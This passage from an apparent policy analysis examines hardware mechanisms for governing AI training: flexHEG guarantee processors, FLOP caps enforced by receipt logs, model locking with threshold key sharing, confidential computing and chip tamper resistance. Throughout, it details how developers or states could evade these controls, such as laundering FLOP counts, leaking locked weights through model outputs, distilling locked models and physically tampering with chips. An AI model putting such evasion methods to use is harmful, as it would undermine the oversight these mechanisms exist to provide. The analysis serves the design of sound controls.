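The best argument for a single platform is that rules go out of date faster than chips wear out. A new feature in the AI chip itself could take up to eight years to reach most advanced training, but a flexHEG update takes months at most. For example, regulators could tighten an outdated network limit on a flexHEG, but not one fixed at the factory. Licenses, caps and fixed sets also need protected keys and some defense against tampering, and a flexHEG has to provide these only once for all three.

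But a guarantee processor is much more complicated than the security blocks in Petrie's licensing design, which do little more than check licenses. It has to run updateable software that can interpret almost any AI workload, including one the owner has deliberately disguised. Some rules may be impossible to automate. For example, if a model is searching a program for security flaws, the chip can't determine whether the user means to fix them or exploit them.

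Early flexHEGs could leave out much of this complexity and might check licenses and cluster sizes at first, then compute graphs years later. Until then, they would do little more than the fixed mechanisms, but owners wouldn't have to replace them when the rules changed. For a government that needs a mechanism within a year or two, a firmware license is still the more realistic choice.

Putting every rule on one platform also lets one serious flaw defeat them all, whereas with separate mechanisms, an attacker who got past the license check would still face the network limit. An ordinary security update should fix such a flaw, but if updates need unanimous approval, a state exploiting the flaw could refuse to sign and escape the rules while its rivals' chips remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

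They use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement. Keeping to it is worth 1 to each side. A state that breaks it first can expect

U × (1 − p) × q,

where U is the value of winning an AI race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the state wins after moving first. Breaking the agreement pays if the result is above 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that agreements could hold if U is 1.5, p is 10% and q is 75%. Those values give 1.01, so the agreement would be about at its breaking point. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, p would have to exceed one-third.

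Enforced rules may raise q, because the other side needs time to unlock its own chips after it discovers the cheating. If the chips only verify claims, the other side can respond at once. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable.

Slower data transfer is a smaller problem, though it may be larger than estimated. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink traffic would use 3% of an H100's computing power. Asad and Grunseid measured something slightly different on Blackwell GPUs, but the 10 to 13% loss of training speed they found would lengthen the reference run from 90 days to between 100 and 103. That loss is far above the 1 to 2% in extra costs that Petrie and Aarne think owners would normally accept. An interlock at the edge of a rack would have much less traffic to encrypt.

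Abuse of the update process is the hardest objection to answer because it follows directly from the flexibility. A fixed set can only limit the size of a cluster, but a flexHEG that began by counting FLOP could later be updated, with enough signatures, to block a rival's models or require owners to report what they were working on. Requiring several states to sign protects each of them from the others, but it does little to protect a company or university from an update that all the states support.

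Using flexHEGs only to verify claims, without forced updates, would remove most of this danger. But the hardware could then no longer stop a training run, which is what Al Ramiah and colleagues want it to do.

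## FLOP caps: stopping a training run at a set amount of computation

Enforcing a FLOP cap on a training run requires counting the computation that every chip contributed to the model, and a meter on each chip is not enough to do that.

### Why a cap on each chip is easy to stay under

In the reference run, each of the 3,200 chips performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Suppose a regulator limited every chip to 3 × 10^21 FLOP per quarter, to stop the run just short of 10^25 FLOP. The developer could use 6,400 chips instead, which would finish in 45 days and use only about half their allowance. A chip that ran at the same rate all quarter to answer customers' questions would hit the limit without training anything. Licenses that carry a FLOP allowance have the same weakness, because the allowance is also set per chip.

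Capping each job doesn't help much, because a developer could train up to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, save the weights, and continue training in a new job with a fresh allowance. Petrie and Aarne warn that developers could pass off the stages of one large run as several unrelated ones. They also imagine a company that uses its entire data center for one training run but declares 80% of the computing as inference, so that it reports only a fifth of its training compute.

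A cap on a model limits the total number of operations that contribute to its weights, regardless of which chips perform them or when. FlexHEGs could count these operations using their signed receipts.

### Receipts that travel with the data

Petrie and colleagues would trace the receipts all the way back to the random weights at the start of training and add up the FLOP. Petrie and Aarne sketch how this could work on a large cluster, with each flexHEG's guarantee processor keeping a log:

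1. Each chip is off long enough to clear its memory, then restarts with a new ID and a count of zero.
2. The guarantee processor adds the chip's operations to that count as it works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the whole log goes first. The log has one line for each chip that could have influenced the data, with that chip's ID and count.
4. The receiving processor copies any lines it doesn't have. If it already has a line for a chip, it keeps the higher count.
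5. The sum of the lines is the total behind the result. Under a cap, the processor blocks any operation that would take the total over the limit.

The separate lines prevent double counting. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, then trains two copies of it on different data for 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, and finally merges them by averaging their weights. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the logs would contain:

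| Work | Log of branch A | Log of branch B | Log after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Branch A | 2 | – | 2 |
| Branch B | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The two branches share a base, so the true total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP allows the merge and leaves the developer 10^24 FLOP. Adding the two branch totals would count the base twice and give 14 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would block the merge.

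Without separate lines, the error would make a cap useless in ordinary training. If all 3,200 chips added up each other's totals after every batch, they would count the same work thousands of times. At 7.5 seconds per batch, the tally would pass 10^25 FLOP at the third exchange, less than 30 seconds into a 90-day run.

Each log line takes about 28 bytes, so the reference run's log would be about 90 KB, while one full exchange of gradients is 200 GB. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a million chips would be 30 MB. If a chip keeps computing while it sends data, its log must include a margin for operations it has not yet done, and the processor stops the transfer if the chip exceeds that margin.

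The count can be too high because it includes everything that could have influenced a result. If a developer abandons an experiment and starts another on the same chips without restarting them, the abandoned work stays in the log. The count can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at writing out a line of reasoning. It could miss a lot of work in reinforcement learning, where the developer may discard most of a model's attempts.

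Data from outside the system is a harder problem. A developer could copy half-trained weights to an ordinary computer, discard the log, and load them again as "training data" with no history. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering and suggest two defenses. Auditors could inspect incoming data to check that people created it, then record a hash, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Alternatively, the chips could accept unexplained data only after a long delay.

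With a cap of 10^25 and a three-month delay, reaching 10^26 would take ten stages with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits in a similar example and get 30 months. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough for developers who split a run into parallel parts, but that looks too optimistic now that low-communication training lets pods work for many minutes between exchanges. If the pods exchanged data every 1,000 seconds, a five-second delay would take up at most 0.5% of their time.

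### Three places to put the meter

All of this assumes that each chip can count its own operations. Ansari compares three designs:

| Meter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters already on the chip | Cheapest, since the circuits exist | Designed for debugging and accessible through firmware |
| Petrie's security blocks, spread over the chip | Thousands of independent meters | The blocks lie exposed, with no sealed boundary |
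| A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure |

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. But of the three designs, only the guarantee processor includes a way to pass records from chip to chip. The other two could cap the computation done on one chip, but could not by themselves cap the total used to train a model.

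Petrie's security blocks are particularly ill-suited to a FLOP cap because each block counts only the operations it authorizes. Those operations may not be arithmetic, so someone would have to convert thousands of different counts into FLOP.

The designs can also work together. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a guarantee processor could get its local count from the chip's performance counters, the code the chip runs, or its power use. The accuracy of the existing counters therefore matters even for a flexHEG.

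Nvidia engineers have tested it. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, estimate how hard a GPU is working from two readings:

share of peak speed ≈ share of cycles in which the matrix circuits are active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

For example, if an H100's matrix circuits are active in half of all cycles and its clock runs at 80% of the maximum, the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The peak is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 40% is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed in the reference case.

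On matrix multiplications of known size, at least 95% of the estimates in every test configuration were within two percentage points of the true figure, after correcting for padding (the zeros a chip adds when a matrix doesn't fill its fixed-size tiles). At 40% of peak speed, an error of two points is 5% of the total, so a cap on a run of 10^25 FLOP could allow for an error of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Results were less consistent on real training jobs. Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with figures from developers' own software on 608 jobs. For jobs on 1,024 GPUs, the two differed by an average of 4.1 percentage points when the software showed 35% utilization, a relative gap of about 12%. The largest disagreements tended to come from errors in the software. In one group of jobs, it overstated the number of operations about threefold because it ignored a step that shrinks the data before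 most of the processing. Developers' reported totals can evidently be far off even when the developers are honest, which is a good argument for measuring them independently.

But converting the activity these counters record into FLOP requires knowing the number format. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per cycle as 16-bit ones, so an owner who trained in 8-bit but reported 16-bit would halve the apparent total. The rule would also have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one toward the cap.

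Energy use can serve as a check on the operation count, since each operation takes a roughly predictable amount of energy. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the energy counter on the A100's processor, and instead uses a 5% tolerance documented for much older chips. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) proposes inferring activity from timing and memory behavior when nobody can trust the chip's own counters. Those measurements give statistical signs that a GPU is busy, so they might expose a false operation count, but they can't provide the accurate count that a FLOP cap needs.

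### Operations performed and operations needed

Even a perfectly accurate meter can record more computation than an honest developer declares. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra FLOP come from recomputation. Training produces intermediate results that the chips need again later, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time.

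A cap has to specify whether it limits the operations performed or only those the model needed. If it limits operations performed, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would stop this run two-thirds of the way through. If it limits only the operations the model needed, an operator could claim the other 5 × 10^24 FLOP as recomputation, recompute less than it claimed, and use the difference to train a secret model. Two such runs would free enough computation for a third run of 10^25 FLOP.

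Scher and Thiergart raise this as a problem for compute accounting, in which operators show that their declared work leaves too little chip time for a violation. Receipts mostly avoid it because the secret model would have its own log. Counting operations performed therefore seems better for a cap, although a developer short of memory would get less useful training from the same allowance.

Counting this way also works against developers who spread a run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models a run on 34 sites with 16 chips each, linked by ordinary 100 Mbps internet connections. Hardware costing about $31 million could do the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP of conventional training within two years. At the assumed efficiency of 37%, the chips would actually perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The small sites also limit the size of the AI model, so it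 would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A receipt-based cap of 10^25 FLOP would stop this run a little over a third of the way through, but only if the chips had meters.

### Training computation as a measure of risk

A cap can work as designed and still stop the wrong models. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a training run is a proxy for danger but is "unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy in the future". The revoked US executive order already used two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, so the same amount of computation did not always imply the same risk.

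The most obvious problem with a fixed cap is that training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped GPT-4 about halfway through training. DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later and generally scored higher than the original GPT-4, would have used about a third of the cap.

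Developers can also build on existing models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes model expansion, which means training a small model and then adding new parts to it. In one set of experiments, this reached the same performance with about 50% less computation. If a law applies the threshold to each stage separately, both stages could stay below it. Using receipts to add the stages together would close that loophole, but the reduction in computation would remain, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow a model as good as one that normally takes 2 × 10^25.

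Fine-tuning is easy to count toward a cap if the model comes with a receipt for the computation used to train it. Models already in circulation, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have no receipt, and anyone can download them. A chip would treat the downloaded file as outside data. Regulators could keep a list of known models and their training totals, but Llama 3.1 405B exceeds a 10^25 FLOP cap, so a strict rule would forbid even harmless fine-tuning of it.

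Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, is harder still. Under Petrie and Aarne's rule, text from a flexHEG chip would carry a log of all the computation behind it, including the larger model's training, and that total would count toward the smaller model's cap. This closes the loophole in principle, but it would make synthetic training data from any model near the cap almost unusable. The text also loses its log as soon as somebody posts it online, and auditors would struggle to tell it from human writing.

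The usual response to improving algorithms is for regulators to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance, measured by a broad set of tests, with less computation than the previous best. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. This approach is sensible if authorized parties can update the meters.

Lower caps affect many more people, however. A treaty that Scher and others proposed in 2025 would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23. At the reference speed, 320 chips could reach the training limit in 90 days, and 32 chips could reach the fine-tuning limit in the same time. The study of distributed training estimates that the hardware for a 10^24 FLOP run, with 16 H100s at each of two sites, would cost $1.6 million. With caps this low, regulators would have to meter universities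 and small companies as well as the largest developers.

Ansari notes that training runs have been doubling in size about every six months, and that one group of researchers has recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A higher threshold may be reasonable for a law that decides who must file safety reports, since more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. But a cap meant to prevent dangerous models would have to come down as training became more efficient, even if typical training runs were growing.

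Lowering the cap does little to limit the capability a model gains from inference. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that heavy inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match a capability that would otherwise take 10^26, though these figures are illustrative and not measured. The EU's threshold does not cover inference, and neither did the revoked US order. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for identifying models that need a closer look, but that regulation can't rely on them alone.

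Answering a question takes little computation compared with a training run, even when that computation is greatly increased. Generating one token takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in computation. The same increase for this answer would bring the total to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 83 minutes on one chip at the reference speed. In practice it would take longer, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. Few companies could afford this for every customer, but almost anyone with a powerful model could afford it for a few important questions.

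Regulators could extend the cap to inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that the threshold would then depend on both the model and how people use it, and suggests that a second, lower training threshold might be one way to rescue the approach. Receipts could in principle count the computation behind each answer, and a guarantee processor could stop at a limit. But a user could split a large task into thousands of separate questions, much as a developer can split a training run. Linking the questions would require tracking what each user asks, and a limit on all inference would also restrict ordinary work.

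## Model locking: making trained weights unusable without approval

A FLOP cap has no further effect once a developer has finished training a model within it. The developer can then sell the weights or post them online, and nobody can recall the copies. Under model locking, the weights leave the chips only in encrypted form, and the developer needs an outside body's approval to use them anywhere else.

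### From training to release

Al Ramiah and colleagues took the idea from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, who describe it as one possible rule for a flexHEG. Put together, the two descriptions give roughly this sequence:

1. The developer trains on chips whose guarantee processors control everything that goes in and out. Inside a chip, the weights are ordinary numbers, since the chip has to calculate with them.
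2. When weights leave a chip, the guarantee processor encrypts them first. The other chips in the cluster keep the key in protected hardware, so they can read the weights and training continues.
3. The developer tests the model on the same chips. Prompts go in and readable answers come out, but the saved copy of the weights on the developer's disk is unreadable.
4. The developer applies for release and submits evidence, such as the results of safety tests.
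5. If the outside body approves, it gives the key to the chips that will run the model.

One short key is enough for a whole model. If the reference run produces a model with 100 billion weights, the file takes up 200 GB, but a typical key is 32 bytes. To admit a new data center, the outside body encrypts those 32 bytes with the public keys of the chips there. The file itself can travel by any route, even through a public website.

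The approving body might allow a model to run only on one customer's chips, or on any chip with the same protections. Petrie and colleagues point out that the second option would let anyone use the model but not remove its safeguards. The body could also publish the key, but it could not undo this.

The test stage is vulnerable because answers have to leave the chips in readable form. If developers could run any program, they could write one that disguised the weights as answers. At 2.1 MB/s, the output rate of a service generating a million tokens a second, all 200 GB of weights would leave the chips in about 26 hours, or in less than seven if they were rounded to four bits each.

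Besides encrypting the files, the guarantee processor therefore has to check the program or limit how much text can leave. With a limit of 1 GB a day, enough for about 470 million tokens of answers, the rounded weights would take 50 days to leak. A stricter option, also from the 2024 report, is to run a fixed test program and release only its result, such as a pass or fail.

### Three key holders out of five

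Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a release could require several parties to approve it jointly, but they don't give a design. A standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, the key to a model's weights could be split among three national regulators, a treaty organization and a group of safety evaluators, so that any three of the five must agree before it can be reconstructed.

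Take a key that is simply the number 42. A protected device picks two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and uses them to write a formula:

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 2x²

It gives the holders the values for x = 1 to 5, which are 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117, and then erases the formula. Three values are enough to work out a formula of this kind. The first three holders can recover the key, which is the value at x = 0:

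f(0) = 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42

The first two holders alone know only that the key equals the third holder's number minus 33. Any key is still possible. (Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so the size of a share gives nothing away.)

One holder can't decrypt the model alone, and can't block its release if three of the others agree. A single holder can still refuse to take part, or tell the public that an application has come in. The trade-off is the same as with license signatures. Here, three refusals block a release, and the model can still be decrypted if two shares are lost.

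The key is most at risk when the holders combine three shares. If they did this on an ordinary computer, any of them could copy the complete key and later unlock the model without the others. They would have to combine the shares inside a protected device, which would encrypt the key for the approved chips and then erase its own copy. Each model would also need a separate key, so that approving one didn't unlock another.

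Alternatively, the chips could store the whole key and release it only when three of the five holders have signed a request. But as with licensing, whoever can approve new firmware can remove the lock, so five careful key holders offer little protection if two other people can sign an update.

### Guarded buildings, confidential computing and hardware-bound models

Three other arrangements also keep weights away from people who shouldn't have them, and it is easy to mistake them for model locking. They differ mainly in how much they restrict the developer:

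| Arrangement | Who controls release | Can the developer publish the weights alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Model locking | An outside body | No, if the hardware is secure |
| Guarded data center | Whoever secures the site | Only by getting a copy past the guards |
| Ordinary confidential computing | Usually the model's owner | Yes |
| Hardware-bound model | The model's owner | Yes |

The published estimate of one to five years for model locking is based on the guarded data center, which Scher and Thiergart proposed so that monitors would know where every copy of a model was running. This approach works with today's chips, but every user has to connect to one of a small number of buildings, whereas a locked model file can safely leave the data center.

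Confidential computing is technically much closer to model locking. As Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains, a key broker releases a model's decryption key only after the hardware has proved what software it is running. This lets a company install its model on a customer's machines without the customer's staff being able to copy it.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a recent version of model locking from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. The protected program asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, and the hardware signs a reply that ties the challenge to that launch. The broker checks the signatures and confirms that the certificates behind them have not been revoked, then sends a key that only that program can open. The model's builder sets the conditions for access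 and can withdraw it later.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is less informative because its 91 checks use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification.

An outside body could run such a broker or sign the conditions in the builder's place, but the builder would still have the original, unencrypted weights. The arrangement therefore restricts customers and thieves but not the company that trained the model, which a model lock also has to restrict.

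Hardware-bound models come from research on protecting intellectual property. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava trained image classifiers to depend on a secret key stored in the user's chip. Without the key, accuracy dropped by 73 to 80%. NNSplitter, a 2023 scheme by Tong Zhou and colleagues, alters a few weights and keeps the correct values in protected hardware. Altering 275 of one classifier's more than 11 million weights cut its accuracy to 10% on a test with ten categories, which is no better than guessing.

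These schemes add little overhead because so little has to stay secret. However, a thief gets a mostly intact model and can try to repair it with more training, while a properly encrypted file would give them nothing to start from. The NNSplitter classifier was also about 9,000 times smaller than the 100-billion-weight model. In both schemes the developer chooses the secret, so neither would delay a release the developer wanted.

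### Confidential training on many chips

A lock has to cover every chip in a training run, and until recently the encryption between chips was far too slow for that. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as on unprotected ones. The GPUs pass gradients around a ring in small pieces, and each GPU had to encrypt every piece it sent and decrypt every piece it received. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, took 41.6 times as long to train, but sending fewer, larger pieces reduced that to about three times.

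Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. That largely explains why the performance loss in Asad and Grunseid's training tests was only 10 to 13%. With 8-bit arithmetic, each training step took 24% longer, because faster calculation makes communication a bigger share of the total time. For inference, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports performance losses of 1 to 7.5% on the newer B300.

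Older chips are less suitable. The H100 and H200 have a protected mode for eight GPUs, but to improve performance, Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted in that mode. An owner who tapped those links could read the weights.

Eight GPUs are also too few to train the 100-billion-weight model in a common setup. That takes 1,600 GB of memory, and an eight-GPU Blackwell server has about 1,464 GB of usable memory, though this is easily enough to run the model. Larger protected groups are becoming available. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin chips are in full production and that their confidential computing covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Super Protocol (2026) lists support for existing 72-GPU Blackwell racks, announced on October 21, 2026. Cloud companies are still adding the feature. CoreWeave, for example, has said it intends to offer it on Rubin servers due in the last quarter of 2026.

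Traffic between servers is still a problem, at least on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the direct path from a GPU to the network card, so data has to pass through the servers' main processors at roughly 10 GB/s per GPU. They did not measure the effect on training. If a server sent 200 GB of gradients after every batch, its eight GPUs would need at least 2.5 seconds, a third of the 7.5 seconds the reference run spends on each batch. A new standard for connecting devices could restore the direct path, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it.

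Low-communication training would nearly eliminate this delay. With one exchange every 133 batches, a 2.5-second delay per exchange adds about 0.25% to training time. The methods that weaken fixed sets would therefore make it easier to train a locked model across many servers.

A lock would also have to work on chips from companies other than Nvidia. elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic trains and runs models on TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A rule requiring locked training could therefore push developers toward one supplier.

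None of this hardware locks a model yet, because confidential computing protects the developer as the customer during training, and the developer's own software can read the weights and send them anywhere. A lock would need software that does not send the weights out. The outside body would have to approve that software, and attestation would have to check it each time it starts.

That could be awkward on the 72-GPU Blackwell racks, where Super Protocol says customers must build and harden the operating system and all the other software themselves. To enforce a lock, the outside body would have to inspect all of this software and approve every change, and developers change their training code often. A guarantee processor would avoid much of this work because it would control what data leaves the hardware, whatever software the developer ran. Both versions would fail if the owner could extract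 keys by physically attacking the chips.

### What a lock leaves open

A lock would be useful against theft, because an employee who copied the weights or a hacker who broke into the storage system couldn't use them without also defeating the security of an authorized chip. Developers want this protection for commercial reasons, so they might help pay for it. A lock can also delay a release for as long as the key holders refuse to approve it, which gives evaluators time to test the model.

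The lock does not stop the developer from using the model, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, the 3,200 chips in the reference run could generate about 200,000 tokens a second, or 17 billion a day, with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The developer could use those tokens to write software, plan a cyberattack or develop its next model without needing a key. The outside body could limit use to a testing allowance, but then the lock would become a form of licensing.

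People can also copy much of a locked model's ability by training another model on its answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its R1 model, and that one with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various tests. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, the whole set would take up 8.5 GB, a small fraction of the 200 GB file. Training a 32-billion-weight model on the set once would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 22 days on a single chip at the reference speed.

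The student is usually weaker than its teacher and must start from a capable base model. Even so, a developer could copy a locked model this way before anyone approved its release, using text from the test stage and chips without a lock. Outsiders could do the same once the model was available to customers. Limiting output to 1 GB a day would slow the copying, but 8.5 GB could still get out in nine days.

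A simpler way around the lock is also to train on chips without it from the start, so that the weights are never encrypted. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require locked chips for large or high-risk training runs, audit the facilities, and monitor for unapproved public releases. Monitoring releases can expose a violation only after the weights are out.

The point in training at which the lock begins also matters. The 2024 report gives the example of locking only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a developer could split the run, as they could under a cap on each job, and do the last tenth on 320 ordinary chips in about 90 days. Locking every training run from the beginning would prevent this, but it would also cover a lot of harmless research.

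Regulators could also restrict the chips that run models. Scher and Thiergart consider requiring nearly all AI chips to run only approved models, and estimate that this would take two to six years. Few chips would then run a stolen or secretly trained model. They think restricting models this way would be very difficult even for those that need more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible for those that run on consumer hardware, which would include many small models trained on a larger model's answers.

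Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend pairing the lock with FLOP caps or licenses. The most dangerous models would then never be built, and the lock would only have to control the release of models below the cap. This answers the objection about internal use for any model above the cap. The lock would still be useful because a model under the cap could be more capable than regulators expected. In that case, the key holders could withhold approval, and the license issuer could stop renewing permits for the chips running the model inside the company.

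The combination is less effective against copying a model by training a student model on its outputs, because that training takes so little computation. It also doesn't make locking available any sooner, because a cap that follows a model across many chips needs the same kind of trusted processor as a lock, and a government that wanted both would have to wait for it. Developers can already use confidential computing to protect their weights from thieves, but not to prove that they can't release the weights themselves.

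## How much tampering each mechanism could withstand

With all five mechanisms, the chip's owner physically possesses the hardware and can take it apart in private. How long a mechanism can withstand tampering depends on the owner's equipment, how many chips they need to compromise, and whether they mind getting caught.

### The attackers

Ansari groups attackers by what they can do to a chip. Companies trying to avoid license fees or reporting duties mostly look for weaknesses in software, such as a flaw in the license check. Signed firmware and secure boot can counter many of these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack selected chips physically, using equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories where specialists can open a chip, probe its circuits and rewire them.

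Organized smugglers belong in the middle group. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. At about $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the shipment would be worth $120 million, so the smuggler could spend a lot on breaking a lock.

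The January 2024 CNAS report used a different scale, which divides settings into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A covert attacker cheats only if it expects to avoid detection, while an open attacker no longer cares whether it is detected. Petrie and Aarne think a company could involve only a few trusted employees in an attack because it would fear whistleblowers, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions cheating. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert attack and thousands to an open one.

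The most skilled attackers can't always tamper openly. A state that wants to stay in a treaty has excellent laboratories but must hide its tampering. A smuggler has fewer resources but can work with little fear of inspection, because inspectors don't know where the chips are.

### How many chips an attacker has to break

An attacker has to repeat some attacks, such as altering the circuits to remove a license check, on every chip. But a single firmware flaw, stolen signing key or back door added at the factory can defeat the mechanism on every chip of the same type.

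Suppose a physical attack costs $1 million to develop and $10,000 for each chip, while finding a usable firmware flaw costs $10 million and then works on any number of chips. These prices are made up, but they show how much the number of chips matters:

| Chips to break | What the attacker gains | Physical attack | Firmware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A copy of a locked model, or a false log for a FLOP cap | $1.01 million | $10 million |
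| 13 | A link between the pods of a fixed set | $1.13 million | $10 million |
| 3,200 | The reference run without licenses | $33 million | $10 million |

FLOP caps are in the first row because chips rely on each other's logs. A single broken chip might be able to pass on half-trained weights with a false log, and the FLOP count would start again.

The 3,200 chips would cost about $160 million, so the physical attack adds about a fifth. If the attack ruined one chip in five, the attacker would need 4,000 chips and the extra cost would rise to $81 million. At two days per chip, ten workstations would take 640 days to process 3,200 chips, seven times as long as the training run.

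Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit thousands of chips one by one. On these numbers, the cost would deter most companies, but hardly a government willing to spend billions, the opponent Scher and Thiergart had in mind. For such a government, the delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

Ansari worries more about states planting a back door during design, manufacturing or packaging, because it would affect a whole production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures, found none sufficient alone, and recommended combining several. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, attackers have more trouble finding their security features, but defenders also have more trouble finding a planted circuit.

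### Leaving evidence or fighting back

Tamper-evident hardware shows an inspector that somebody has interfered with it. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to tampering automatically, for example by erasing its keys. O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" only for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to break, so an enclosure could be tamper-proof against a company but not against a state.

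Evidence of tampering is easier to provide, because a seal probably needs no battery or self-destruct circuit and data centers already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals from nuclear inspections, although attackers can apparently defeat some of the older ones. Defeating the seals on a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed would be much harder.

An enclosure that responds to tampering has to keep working when the owner unplugs it, so it usually needs a battery. Erasing keys protects a secret, but an owner who only wants to escape a license may not need the keys, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip as well. A capacitor discharge could disable existing chips, and new chips could contain thousands of tiny one-way switches that ruin the circuit when triggered.

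One design between the two derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall, so cutting the wall destroys the key and no battery is needed. But generating the key can take seconds, while active sensors react in milliseconds. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip can't run without something the key encrypts, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, that protection would fail on every chip.

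### What the standards test

FIPS 140-3, the main US standard for hardware that stores secret keys, covers physical security, software security, and leaks through side channels such as power use. It has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence. Level 4 requires a module to detect a break-in from any direction and erase its keys, and to cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

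In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. The rating shows that a device passed a set of tests, but not how much a state would have to spend to break it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

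These devices are also much easier to enclose than an AI server. The 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack can give off about 86 kilowatts of heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points to cooling and fast data links as particular difficulties, since heat and data both have to cross the enclosure's wall.

Petrie and Aarne consider putting a security layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. A layer further out would have to let air or liquid through for cooling. Metal foam could let air in while blocking a straight path for a probe, and radio sensors could detect whether anyone had changed the foam's shape. Engineers would have to test such a design against attackers and months of heavy use.

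### The attacks on confidential computing

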